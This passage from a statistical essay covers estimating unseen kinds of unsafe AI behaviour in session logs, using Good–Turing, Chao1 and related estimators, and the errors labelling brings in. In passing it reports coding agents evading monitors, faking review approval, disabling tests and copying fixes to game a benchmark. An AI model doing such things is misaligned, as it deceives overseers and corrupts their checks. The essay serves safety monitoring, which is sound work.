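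The invented data give 0.67, about 1.9 standard deviations below 1, so they too suggest that the review is far from finding every kind on the list. The list could still be finite. Suppose a model had exactly 1,000 kinds of unsafe behaviour, all equally common, and each appeared on average 0.5 times in a sample of the size reviewed. Reviewers would find about 303 kinds once and 76 twice, which gives a corrected count of 0.5. Gale and Sampson similarly argue that English vocabulary must be finite but is open for practical purposes, because no sample of a manageable size contains more than a small fraction of it.

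A corrected count above 1 would suggest that reviewers had seen most of the moderately rare kinds, but it would not rule out much rarer ones. The thousand one-in-a-billion kinds in the earlier example would add only about one singleton to the review, too few to change the ratio noticeably.

### Tests on simulated and real text

Gale tested the method on twenty simulated texts of 100,000 words each. The vocabularies ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 words, and the probability of each word followed a power law in its rank, with exponents from −1.1 to −1.4. He compared estimated and true average probabilities for words that appeared zero to ten times. He measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and the table gives the root-mean-square error converted back into a factor.

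| Method | Typical error factor |
|---|---|
| Simple Good–Turing | 1.15 |
| Cross-validation, using each half of the text to check the other | 1.5 |
| Adding a half to every count | 3 |
| Adding one divided by the vocabulary size to every count | 400 |

The last two methods did worst on unseen words, even though Gale gave them the true vocabulary size, which an analyst would not normally know. Simple Good–Turing was most accurate for unseen words, where it uses no smoothing. Its error was about 5% at the higher counts and somewhat larger at the counts in between, near the point where it switches from raw values to the line. Vocabulary size made little difference.

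These texts suited the method because Gale drew every word independently and the word probabilities followed a power law, which tends to produce points close to a straight line. Gale and Sampson expected larger errors on real text, where words are not independent.

They did test the method on one real case, pairs of adjacent words in 44 million words of news articles, split at random into two halves. For pairs seen one to nine times, the corrected counts from one half were within 1% of the counts in the other half. But this sample had two million singletons, so the method kept the raw values at all those counts and the test hardly involved the line. In a safety review with 60 singletons, by contrast, the line supplies every corrected count.

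### The case against fitting the line by least squares

Statisticians have criticised this way of fitting power laws. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 (a slope of −2.5 on a log–log plot). Least squares on the logarithms of the frequencies estimated the exponent as about 1.5. Maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49.

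Bauke (2007), in *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods*, repeated a similar experiment 500 times and got average estimates of 1.60 from least squares and 2.50 from maximum likelihood. He gives two reasons why least squares fails. Large values that are missing from the sample leave no points on the plot, which makes the slope too shallow. Least squares also treats every point as equally uncertain, but the points for rare outcomes are much more uncertain on a logarithmic scale.

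Simple Good–Turing deals with the first problem by averaging in the zeros. This resembles logarithmic binning, which groups the data into increasingly wide intervals before fitting the line. Binning raised Bauke's average estimate to 2.40, close to the true value, but Clauset and colleagues still got about 1.5 with it. Bauke, who had failed to reproduce a large bias reported in an earlier study, suspected that the result depends on how the binning is done. *Power-law Distributions in Information Science* (2010) defends least squares on binned data as a supplement to maximum likelihood, especially when the data may not follow a pure power law, but warns against ever using it on unbinned data.

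The second problem remains. In the fit, Simple Good–Turing gives the one kind seen 800 times the same weight as the 60 kinds seen once. Gale and Sampson say in a note that they think equal weights are a good choice, but do not explain why. The effect is visible in their speech data. As in the invented data, three times as many patterns were seen once as were seen twice, so the raw corrected count is also 0.67. But the fitted slope for the speech data is −1.39, and the line gives a corrected count of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the invented data. The difference comes from the shape of the data at higher counts.

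Clauset and colleagues add that a good fit is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions, such as the log-normal, can look almost straight on a log–log plot over a wide range. *Besting Good–Turing* argues more broadly that Good's smoothing procedures all have little theoretical justification and that the results depend on which one the analyst picks. Its method doesn't require this choice, and always gives a higher probability to an outcome seen more often.

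These objections make little difference to the corrected counts in the invented data. Fitting a power law to the 126 kinds by maximum likelihood gives a slope of −1.74 and a corrected count for singletons of 0.60 instead of 0.63. Using only the counts from one to nine gives a slope of −1.50 and a corrected count of 0.71. At high counts, the correction is tiny whatever the slope.

The switching rule offers little protection against a bad slope in a sample this small. With 60 singletons and a threshold of 1.96, the analyst would accept the line's value for singletons at any slope between about −1.0 and −2.6. That range is tolerable when the slope only adjusts the probabilities of known behaviours, but predicting how many new kinds will appear in unreviewed sessions requires a much more precise slope.

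## From a probability to a number of behaviours

No sample of sessions can show that a model has at most 500 kinds of unsafe behaviour, because the model could always have more kinds that are too rare to appear in it. Suppose a model has a million extra kinds, each with a probability of one in 10^15 per session. Their combined probability is one in a billion, so a review of a million sessions has only a one in 1,000 chance of containing any of them. A billion extra kinds, each a thousand times rarer still, would have the same combined probability and be just as hard to detect.

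Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, prove a formal version of this. If a rule for turning counts into an upper limit on the number of kinds gives a correct limit at least 95% of the time for every possible population, it must often give infinity as its answer. By their formula, this happens at least 59% of the time if each kind has an even chance of appearing in the sample. They quote Good, who thought one could usually find only a lower bound.

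The missing mass does not have this problem. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* gives an example with infinitely many kinds: the possible gaps between one use of the word "whatever" and the next. In simulated samples of 500 gaps, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of further gaps with a length not yet seen was 36.6%, and the true figure was 38.7%.

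Statisticians who do estimate a total usually assume that no kind is rarer than some known probability. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) points out that the estimate is impossible without an assumption of this sort. A developer has no good reason to believe it about unsafe behaviour, but can get a similar result by asking only how many unseen kinds have a probability of at least, say, one in 100 million. Each of these kinds adds at least 0.01 per million to the missing mass, which is about 60 per million in total, so there are at most about 6,000 of them.

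### A lower limit on the unseen kinds

The best-known lower limit is Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*, derive it from two Good–Turing estimates. In the invented data, the unseen kinds have a combined probability of 60 per million, and a singleton has an average probability of 0.67 per million. Kinds that never appeared should on average be no more common than kinds that appeared once. If the unseen kinds average at most 0.67 per million each and add up to 60 per million, there must be at least 60/0.67 = 90 of them. In general, the limit is

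f_1² / (2f_2)

The step about averages sounds reasonable but needs a proof. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give one using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that (Σab)² is never more than Σa² × Σb². For a kind with probability p, let a be (1 − p)^(n/2) and b be p(1 − p)^(n/2 − 1). Then:

- Σa² is the average number of unseen kinds.
- Σab is the average of f_1, divided by n.
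- Σb² is twice the average of f_2, divided by n(n − 1).

Putting these into the inequality gives the same limit multiplied by (n − 1)/n, which is practically 1 for a million sessions. Chao and Colwell count the sampling units in which each species appears, so their version also covers sessions that show several kinds of behaviour.

Chao1 is close to the true number if the unseen kinds and the singletons all have about the same probability, however much the common kinds vary. If some of the unseen kinds are much rarer than the singletons, the true number is higher, possibly by a large factor. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple estimators based on singletons tend to underestimate when the sample is 1% to 5% of a varied population. A developer who reviews 1% of traffic is at the bottom of that range.

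Using more of the counts can raise the limit. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) criticises Chao1 for using only f_1 and f_2. Mao and Lindsay give a series of limits, of which Chao1 is the first. The second also uses f_3 and f_4, and the third adds f_5 and f_6. For the invented data, the first three limits are 90, 149 and 194. Mao and Lindsay applied the series to a genetics data set with 1,825 observed genes, and the first five limits rose from about 4,060 unseen genes to about 6,210. If the averages were known exactly, the series would approach the true number, but in practice each further limit depends on smaller and noisier counts.

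Even the figure of 90 is uncertain, because f_1 and f_2 vary by chance. If they vary independently like Poisson counts, the figure's standard deviation is about 31. With 95% confidence, a developer can claim only about 40 or 50 unseen kinds.

Chao1 has already been used on logs, though not logs of unsafe behaviour. In *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025) use it to judge how much of a stream of business records an analyst needs to look at. They warn that it assumes a finite number of kinds, and that its estimates grow towards infinity if the number is not finite.

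### An upper limit for a fixed number of sessions

Each new kind must appear in at least one session, so the expected number of new kinds in m further sessions is at most m times the missing mass. For the 99 million unreviewed sessions, that limit is 5,940.

This ceiling has the same margin of error as the missing mass, so it could be as high as 7,900, or 21,500 if the margin must hold for any distribution.

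The number of new kinds would reach the ceiling only if none of them appeared twice in the 99 million sessions. That seems unlikely, because the 2,000 unsafe sessions in the reviewed sample showed only 126 kinds, an average of about 16 sessions per kind. But the new kinds are rarer, so they would recur less often.

The lower limit of 90 also applies to the next 99 million sessions. If all the unseen kinds were as common as the average singleton, there would be about 90 of them, and almost all would appear in those sessions. If they were rarer, some would not appear, but there would have to be enough additional kinds to raise the expected number of new ones. The developer can therefore expect between 90 and 5,940 new kinds, ignoring the sampling error in both figures.

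### Predicting the next million sessions

For a shorter forecast, the counts give a much more precise answer. Good and Toulmin published the formula in 1956. The predicted number of new kinds in a further tn sessions is

t f_1 − t² f_2 + t³ f_3 − t⁴ f_4 + …

To see where it comes from, take a kind that appears λ times on average in a sample of n sessions. The chance that the sample misses it is e^(−λ), and the chance that it then appears in the next tn sessions is 1 − e^(−tλ), which expands to tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both happen. Each term of the product contains e^(−λ)λ^r/r!, the chance that the kind appears exactly r times in the sample. Summed over all kinds, these chances give the averages of f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on.

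The first term, t f_1, is the ceiling from the previous section. The later terms account for some new kinds appearing more than once.

For another million sessions, t is 1, so the formula starts with the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. In the invented data, the kinds seen up to ten times give 60 − 20 + 11 − 7 + 5 − 4 + 3 − 3 + 2 − 2 = 45. Of the nine more common kinds, three were seen an odd number of times and add one each, while six were seen an even number of times and subtract one each. The formula therefore predicts 42 new kinds. Orlitsky and colleagues use Corbet's butterfly data to predict 75 new species for a second two-year expedition.

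The common kinds add random error to this sum. If reviewers had seen the most common behaviour 801 times instead of 800, the prediction would be 44 instead of 42, although the extra case has nothing to do with unseen kinds. These effects cancel out on average, but they make any single prediction less precise.

Eriksson shows how to calculate that error, which had been an open problem. When t is at most 1 and each session shows at most one kind, the variance is approximately the prediction plus the sum of t^(2r) over all the kinds seen, where r is the number of times each was seen. At t = 1 the variance is 42 + 126 = 168, so the standard deviation is 13 and the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 67 new kinds. He also proves that the formula's worst-case mean squared error is at most (1 + t) times the lowest any estimator can achieve, and so at most double.

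The prediction formula still works when a session can show several kinds of unsafe behaviour, but Eriksson has no satisfactory interval for the prediction. If two kinds tend to occur in the same sessions, the developer will tend to discover both or neither, which makes the number of discoveries more variable.

### Why the formula fails further ahead

When t is greater than 1, the powers of t grow and the formula soon becomes useless. At t = 2, the behaviour seen 800 times contributes −2^800, a negative number with 241 digits. At t = 99, the prediction is a negative number with 1,597 digits.

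Stopping after the first few terms doesn't help. At t = 99, the first term is 5,940, the first two add up to about −190,000 and the first three to about 10.5 million. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that for any t above 1, cutting the series off at a fixed point leaves a large error for some distributions, no matter how large the sample is or where the cut is made.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted found a better method in 1976 while studying Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain 884,647 words in all and 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted multiplied each term of the series by a weight that shrinks as r grows, so that the terms for common words drop out. The weight for f_r is the probability of getting at least r heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t), where the analyst chooses k.

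They also looked for the smallest number of unseen words that would fit the counts, and concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words than he used. Chao1 gives a minimum of about 23,800. Neither figure sets an upper limit on how many words he knew.

Forty years later, Orlitsky and colleagues explained why the weights work. As the cut-off moves along the series, the error switches between positive and negative. Choosing the cut-off at random and averaging over the choices cancels many of these errors. Efron and Thisted's weights result from setting the cut-off to the number of heads in k coin tosses. Orlitsky and colleagues found that a coin that lands heads with probability 2/(2 + t) does better, and gave a formula for choosing k from n and t.

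These improvements are still not enough for t = 99. For a million sessions, the recommended k is 9, and the improved method predicts about −1,580 new kinds in the invented data, which is impossible. Leaving out the safe sessions reduces n to 2,000 and the recommended k to 6, and changes the prediction to 290, even though the safe sessions contain no information about how the unsafe ones divide into kinds. Eriksson argues that an estimator ideally shouldn't depend on such padding, but also shows that some dependence is hard to avoid beyond t = 1.

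A smaller k makes the result look more stable. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used Efron and Thisted's weights to estimate how many theorems and diseases various language models could name if asked many more times. The paper set t to 100, close to its value for a 1% review, and chose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing each on part of the data. For example, GPT-4o had named 702 theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189.

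With the invented data and t = 99, those three values of k give 195, 227 and 207 new kinds. The agreement offers little reassurance, because with k = 6 the method predicts only 201 new kinds in an infinite number of sessions, barely more than the 195 it predicts in the next 99 million. In effect, a small k assumes that discoveries will soon stop, and whether they will is one of the things the developer wants to find out.

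### Two models that a review cannot tell apart

A better choice of weights would not solve the problem, because two models can produce the same counts on average and still differ greatly in how many new kinds of behaviour they will show. Models C and D below are examples, with probabilities chosen to match the first four counts in the invented data.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds and their probabilities per million sessions | 209 kinds at 0.36; 44 kinds at 2.8 | 30,000 kinds at 0.001; 81 kinds at 1.2; 28 kinds at 5.1 |
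| Average f_1, f_2, f_3 and f_4 in a million sessions | 60, 20, 11 and 7 | 60, 20, 11 and 7 |
| New kinds in the next million sessions | 47 | 47 |
| New kinds in the next 99 million sessions | 149 | 2,850 |

(Both models could have the same very common kinds as well, which would hardly affect these figures.)

About half of the singletons in model D come from the 30,000 very rare kinds, while none in model C do. The next million sessions would produce roughly as many discoveries in either model, which is why the Good–Toulmin formula works well at t = 1. After that, new kinds begin to run out in model C but not in model D. No formula that uses only these four counts can give the right answer for both models at t = 99.

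Orlitsky and colleagues prove a general limit of this sort. They divide an estimator's error by the largest possible number of new kinds, which is one per further session, then square the result and average it. The lowest worst-case value any estimator can achieve is roughly n^(−c/t), where c is a constant. This equals e^(−c ln(n)/t), so the error becomes small only if t is small compared with ln(n), which is 13.8 for a million sessions.

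Reviewing a billion sessions instead of a million would raise the logarithm only from 13.8 to 20.7. At t = 99, with a million sessions reviewed, their method guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.74. An analyst who ignored the data and always predicted half the maximum would have an error of at most 0.25. The method's guarantee covers the worst case, and many real distributions are easier, but the developer cannot tell from the counts alone whether theirs is one of them.

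Eriksson's own estimator is designed for the range between t = 1 and this limit. He uses a computer to search for the weights with the best worst-case guarantee, instead of deriving them from coin tosses. In simulations with samples of about 1,000, his 95% intervals contained the true number of new kinds between 94.5% and 95.5% of the time at t = 2 for all eight distributions he tried. At t = 5 they did as well for seven of the distributions, but contained the true number only 78% of the time for the eighth, in which 5,000 kinds were all equally common. The limit on how far ahead one can predict still applies to his method, so it does not make predictions at t = 99 reliable.

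### Assuming a power law

To predict further ahead, the analyst has to assume something about kinds too rare to have been seen. Analysts usually assume that the probabilities of rare kinds follow a power law. The number of different kinds found then grows in proportion to n^α, where α, the tail index, is between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, discoveries of new kinds soon become infrequent, and when it is close to 1, they continue at almost the same rate.

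If reviewers have found S kinds in n sessions, they should find S(1 + t)^α in (1 + t)n sessions. The number of new kinds is therefore

S((1 + t)^α − 1)

Eriksson recommends estimating α as f_1/S, the share of observed kinds that are singletons. If the number of kinds grows as n^α, then at the end of the sample it is growing by αS/n per session. The Good–Turing estimate of that rate is f_1/n, and setting the two equal gives α = f_1/S. Corbet had already noticed that this share seemed to stay constant as a collection grew.

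In the invented data, α is 60/126, or 0.476, and the formula predicts about 1,000 new kinds in the 99 million unreviewed sessions. Eriksson also derives an interval for this prediction, which here runs from about 550 to 1,450. The interval allows for chance variation in the sample, but it assumes the power law is true.

The slope of the Simple Good–Turing line gives another estimate of α. Under a power law, f_r falls roughly as r^(−1−α) when r is large, so the slope is roughly −1 − α. The fitted slope of −1.67 gives an α of 0.67, which raises the prediction to about 2,600 new kinds.

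Small differences in the slope greatly change the estimated number of new kinds. The maximum-likelihood slope of −1.74 gives about 3,700, and the slope of −1.50 from the counts up to nine gives about 1,100.

A third estimate of α comes from 2f_2/f_1, which should be about 1 − α under an exact power law. This gives an α of 0.33 and a prediction of only 460. In a large sample from a power law, all three estimates would agree. With 60 singletons, some of the disagreement could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the data do not follow a power law.

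The estimate of 2,600 is probably too high even if the slope is right. At the end of the review, the formula with α = 0.67 gives a rate of 0.67 × 126 = 84 new kinds per million sessions, while the rate estimated from the singletons is 60. The formula also predicts 74 new kinds in the next million sessions, which is above the ceiling of 60 but within that ceiling's margin of error. Keeping the slope but scaling the formula to start at the singleton rate reduces the estimate to about 1,900. Estimating α as f_1/S avoids the conflict because the formula then matches the singleton rate by construction.

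All these predictions rely on the power law continuing far below the probabilities that the review could measure. The rarest kinds in the sample typically occur about once in a million sessions. Many of the new kinds in the rest of the log would be ten or a hundred times rarer, and nothing in the sample can show that they follow the same pattern.

### What a 1% review leaves open

The table gives the expected number of new kinds in the invented data for three lengths of forecast, ignoring sampling error.

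| | Next 1 million sessions (t = 1) | Next 9 million (t = 9) | Next 99 million (t = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, by the reasoning behind Chao1 | 44 | 90 | 90 |
| Good–Toulmin | 42 | Unusable | Unusable |
| Power law, α = f_1/S | 49 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Power law, α from the slope | 74 | 460 | 2,600 |
| Ceiling from the missing mass | 60 | 540 | 5,940 |

At t = 1, the ceiling is only about a third higher than the lower limit. At t = 99, it is 66 times as high. (The Good–Toulmin prediction is slightly below the lower limit at t = 1 because the two use different counts, each with its own chance error.)

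The developer could narrow the range by reviewing more sessions. A second million would reduce t from 99 to 49, but reducing it to 1 would require reviewing 50 million in total, half the log. A second million would still be a useful test of the assumptions. Finding 75 new kinds in it would make the steeper power law look more plausible. Finding 45 would make that law look doubtful, but would do little to distinguish models C and D, which both predict 47.

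The uncertainty matters because the developer's best response depends on how many kinds of unsafe behaviour the reviewers have not seen. Whatever that number is, about 5,940 unreviewed sessions show one of these kinds. If there are 90, each appears in 66 of those sessions on average, so reviewers would soon find most of them and the developer could fix them one at a time. If there are 2,600, each appears in two or three sessions on average, and reviewers would have to read a large part of the log to find most of them. The developer would then do better to work on general safeguards that do not depend on knowing the behaviour in advance than to extend the list of known failures.

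## What counts as one behaviour, and errors in labelling

Unlike the invented reviewers, real reviewers make mistakes and disagree about which sessions show the same kind of behaviour. Their decisions about a few dozen sessions can change some of the estimates more than chance does.

### From sessions to counts

To count unsafe behaviours in a set of sessions, a model first flags sessions that may contain them, and then a model or a person sorts the flagged sessions into kinds. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, describe such a system that ran on real logs at the technology company ByteDance. They collected 252,557 sessions over six weeks from two agent programs: Claude Code, which writes software, and OpenClaw, which handles jobs such as messages and scheduling.

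The study set aside 10,000 sessions from each program to find out what went wrong in them. A cheap, fast model extracted anything that looked undesirable, with the evidence for it. A stronger model grouped the findings that described the same thing. People then chose the groups that recurred and that a search program could locate from events in the log. The study evaluates 28 families of behaviour, including repeating a failed action unchanged and claiming that tests passed without running any.

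Keeping only the groups that recur suits the study's purpose, which is to build tests for other models. But it removes the singletons, so the resulting counts would be useless for a Good–Turing estimate. A developer who wanted the estimate would have to save the stronger model's full list of groups before anyone pruned it.

Other systems sort sessions by clustering, which has similar problems. Sharma and colleagues used k-means, a method in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, so the number of kinds is an input to the analysis, not a finding. Their analysis of 7,200 conversations that could distort a user's grasp of reality produced 132 cluster descriptions, or about one for every 55 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several of Clio's clusters may describe the same behaviour.

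Clio's privacy rule against small clusters would remove far more than the singletons. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker might extract private information from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size. With that minimum, only five of the 126 invented kinds would remain. Anthropic switches the rule off for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

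### How finely to divide

Misbehaviour has no natural unit. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of two behaviours, evading monitors and misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. The examples include merging code without permission, falsely claiming a review agent's approval, and quietly disabling tests. Another team might count these examples as three or more kinds. Min and colleagues use five families just for what an agent claims about its own work.

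Imenkamp and colleagues use a small example to show how much the estimate depends on what counts as one kind. A business log records nine activities in the order A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. If each activity is a kind, two kinds appear once and two appear twice, so Chao1 gives a minimum of one unseen kind. If each pair of consecutive activities is a kind, six kinds appear once and one appears twice, so the minimum is 18.

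Chao1 is almost as sensitive to labelling in the invented data. If a second team decides that 20 of the 60 singletons are really ten kinds seen twice, f_1 falls to 40, f_2 rises to 30, and Chao1 falls from 90 to about 27. If the team instead splits ten of the kinds seen twice into 20 singletons, Chao1 rises from 90 to 320. Either change involves only 20 sessions, or 1% of the unsafe ones.

| Labelling | f_1 | f_2 | New kinds in the next million sessions (Good–Toulmin) | Minimum unseen kinds (Chao1) |
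|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 42 | 90 |
| 20 singletons merged into ten pairs | 40 | 30 | 12 | 27 |
| Ten pairs split into 20 singletons | 80 | 10 | 72 | 320 |
| Ten kinds seen twice merged into common kinds | 60 | 10 | 52 | 180 |

In the last row, merging kinds doubles the estimated minimum even though it reduces the true number of kinds. This happens because merging lowers f_2, which is in the denominator of Chao1.

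The missing mass varies less across these labellings, from 40 to 80 per million, which happens to match the 95% interval from chance alone. Merging kinds can never increase the true missing mass, because a broad category is new only if every narrower category within it is new.

These labellings count slightly different things, and none is wrong in itself, so an estimate means little without the rule for deciding when two sessions show the same kind of behaviour. A developer who wants the count to guide repairs could treat two sessions as the same kind if one fix would deal with both. The developer should write the rule down before the review, because it is tempting to see every odd session as its own kind.

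Software that groups sessions by similarity does not settle which sessions show the same behaviour. *Denoising PCR-amplified metagenome data* addresses the same problem in DNA from mixed samples of microbes, and concludes that grouping similar sequences cannot separate real differences from errors of similar size. A model's summaries of two sessions can likewise differ because the behaviours differ or only because the model used different words.

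### Blind-spot mass and the 95% result

*Blind-Spot Mass* shows how a Good–Turing estimate can depend on how finely the categories are drawn. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. A state is a situation the system may meet in use, and the analyst chooses τ. When τ = 1, blind-spot mass is the same as the missing mass.

One of its data sets, PAMAP2, contains readings from motion sensors worn by people doing everyday activities. The study used 1,533 five-second stretches from two people. Counting each activity as a state gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor, in six bands, raised this to 44, and adding three levels of movement intensity raised it to 78. The blind-spot mass also rose, although the data were the same.

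The paper's main result is that about 95% of the probability lies in states seen fewer than five times. It found this in a different set of sensor data, divided still more finely, and in 275 hospital admissions classified by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. The paper treats the agreement between the two as evidence of a general property of machine-learning systems. That seems too strong, because the figure depends on the chosen categories and would reach 100% in any data set if the analyst divided the states finely enough. With only 275 admissions and such detailed codes, a high figure is hardly surprising.

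The calculation also leaves out unseen states. The paper presents its framework as a Good–Turing method, but it computes its results from each state's observed share of the data, which is zero for an unseen state. With τ = 1, the calculation would always give zero. The 95% is therefore the share of existing observations that belong to thinly covered states.

In the invented data with τ = 5, the observed shares sum to 60 + 40 + 33 + 28 = 161 per million. The Good–Turing estimate adds the 25 sessions from kinds seen exactly five times, giving 186 per million. The difference is modest here, but a developer who wants to know about unseen kinds needs the Good–Turing estimate.

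### False alarms

False alarms distort the estimates most when they are mistaken for new kinds of behaviour. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.01% of sessions, and reviewers record each one as a separate new kind. That adds about 100 singletons, so f_1 rises from 60 to about 160 and the estimated missing mass rises to 160 per million. Chao1 rises from 90 to about 640.

This grader would still be right about 95% of the sessions it flags. *Assessment of Common and Emerging Bioinformatics Pipelines for Targeted Metagenomics* also reports that, for software that identifies microbes from DNA, a high score for labelling accuracy does not guarantee a correct count of the kinds present.

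Reviewing more sessions does not necessarily reduce the error from false singletons. Imenkamp and colleagues note that false singletons can permanently spoil an estimate of what share of the kinds a sample contains, but that their effect on the missing mass fades as the sample grows. The effect on the missing mass does fade if the number of errors is limited, but if the grader keeps making them at a constant rate of 0.01%, the estimate cannot fall much below 100 per million, however many sessions the developer reviews.

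Many real false alarms come in groups, though, rather than as singletons. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged groups of similar conversations, including requests for CV advice and for Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. If the 100 false alarms fell into ten groups of ten, f_1 would stay at 60 and Chao1 at 90. A reviewer would also be more likely to notice the mistake.

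A false alarm can also be counted as a known kind of behaviour. Min and colleagues asked pairs of people to check 100 cases in which their system had confirmed a named behaviour. Both people agreed with the system in 84 cases, both disagreed in five, and they split on the other 11. Errors like these mostly inflate the counts of known kinds. If one is added to a kind seen only once, that kind is counted as seen twice, and the estimates fall.

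### The ecologists' correction

Biologists who sequence DNA from mixed samples have a serious problem with false singletons, because a misread sequence can look like a new species. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) analyse viruses from pig faeces, where 8,025 of the 8,833 observed kinds were singletons. They discard the observed f_1 and estimate its true value from f_2, f_3 and f_4, assuming that errors rarely produce the same false species twice.

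They start from the same inequality as Chao1, moved up by one count, so that f_2 and f_3 give a minimum for the singletons, 2f_2²/(3f_3). They then use Good–Turing frequencies to estimate how far this minimum falls short, and add the difference. The result simplifies to

f_1 ≈ 4f_2²/(3f_3) − f_2 f_3/(2f_4)

For the pig sample, the correction reduces the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831, and the estimated minimum number of kinds, seen and unseen, from 62,057 to 10,261. Two earlier methods gave totals of 1,990 and 846,113 for the same sample, which shows how unreliable such figures can be. In simulations with 2,000 species and a 10% error rate, the corrected singleton count was close to the true one, but it was too low in fairly small samples from very uneven populations.

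The correction does not carry over well to a safety review. In the invented data, where all 60 singletons are genuine, it estimates 33 singletons and reduces Chao1 from 90 to 27. Part of the problem is chance, because the corrected singleton count has a standard deviation of about 27 if the counts vary like Poisson counts. Values of 15, 14 and 4 for f_2, f_3 and f_4 would be unremarkable, yet they give an estimate of −5 singletons. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, which applies the correction to insect DNA, had to adapt it because sparse data could produce negative results.

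Chance is only part of the explanation. For models C and D, the formula gives 33 singletons instead of 60 even when it uses their exact average counts, because their kinds of behaviour vary too much in frequency for the correction to work.

Recurring false alarms distort f_2, f_3 and f_4 as well. Chiu and Chao explain how to replace a doubtful f_2 with an estimate from higher counts, but this makes the result even noisier.

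The formula is more useful as a warning. Chiu and Chao suggest that a large gap between the observed and estimated numbers of singletons is a sign of errors. With 100 false alarms, the invented data would have 160 singletons against an estimate of 33, a gap of more than four standard deviations. With no false alarms, the gap is about one standard deviation, too small to cause concern.

They also found that, as the simulated samples grew, the number of singletons eventually fell if there were no errors but kept rising if there were. This second test could mislead a developer, because the simulated populations had a fixed 2,000 species. Under a power law, the number of genuine singletons also keeps rising.

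A safety team can also look at each singleton and decide whether it is real, which is harder to do with DNA. The insect study calculated how many singletons were surplus and removed that number at random. A few people could read 160 sessions in a few days, and the team would then know which singletons to remove.

Deleting all singletons as probable errors makes the estimated missing mass zero, so it is not a safe alternative. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* points out that, of two popular programs for cleaning DNA data, DADA2 removes singletons and DEBLUR keeps them. It advises researchers to report which program they used, and the same advice applies to a developer's labelling system.

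### Kinds the grader cannot recognise

If the grader does not recognise a behaviour as unsafe, it labels every session that shows it "nothing unsafe". The behaviour then adds nothing to f_1 or any other count, however common it is. A kind that occurs in one session per thousand would appear about 1,000 times in the review and 99,000 times in the rest of the log, and the table of counts would be the same as if it had never occurred. So f_1/n estimates the chance that the next session shows a new kind that the grader can recognise.

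For example, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that some agents taking a software repair test looked through the project's version history, found the correct fix and copied it. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model described it as "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report explaining what to look for.

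A grader that misses sessions at random does much less harm than one that consistently misses particular kinds of behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that their first-stage filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Losing the rest at random would be like reviewing a slightly smaller sample, but if the filter removed every conversation showing a particular kind of behaviour, that kind would never appear. The same applies to longer chains of automated checks, such as the one in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), if sessions must pass early stages to reach later ones.

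Human readers can check some of the sessions that the grader passed, but they can rule out only common blind spots. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen passed sessions and find no unsafe behaviour, they can be 95% confident that the grader is missing it in fewer than about one session per thousand. That limit is still more than 16 times the estimated missing mass.

More targeted searches are better at finding such behaviour. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, a tool that summarises each action an agent takes and places similar actions close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one model's actions are unusually dense compared with other models', and a person looks at examples. They used it to find that several models could recover the answers to a coding test called Commit0 from the version history. After the test's maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0%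 to 18.8%. The researchers estimate that Hodoscope reduces the reading needed to find a problem by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling.

A behaviour that every model shares would not stand out on such a map, and one that occurs only once would not form a dense area. The discoveries also do not come from a random sample, so the developer should add each new behaviour to the grader's instructions and grade the whole random sample again, rather than add the discoveries directly to the counts.

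A simpler precaution is to give the grader an "other" category for behaviour that fits none of the rest. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends this, along with asking the grader to explain each use of the category. This helps with behaviour that the grader marks as unusual, but not with behaviour that it classifies as routine.

### Weighting by severity

The counts give a false claim about a test the same weight as an attempt to disable monitoring. *Blind-Spot Mass* proposes multiplying the probability of each state by a weight for its consequences. In its example, walking has a weight of 0.2, using stairs 0.6 and falling 1.0.

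Reviewers can estimate the average severity that new kinds of behaviour will add to the next session, even though nobody knows how serious the unseen kinds are. To do this, they add up the weights of the singletons and divide by n. The argument from leaving out one session at a time still works here, because reviewers know how serious each singleton was.

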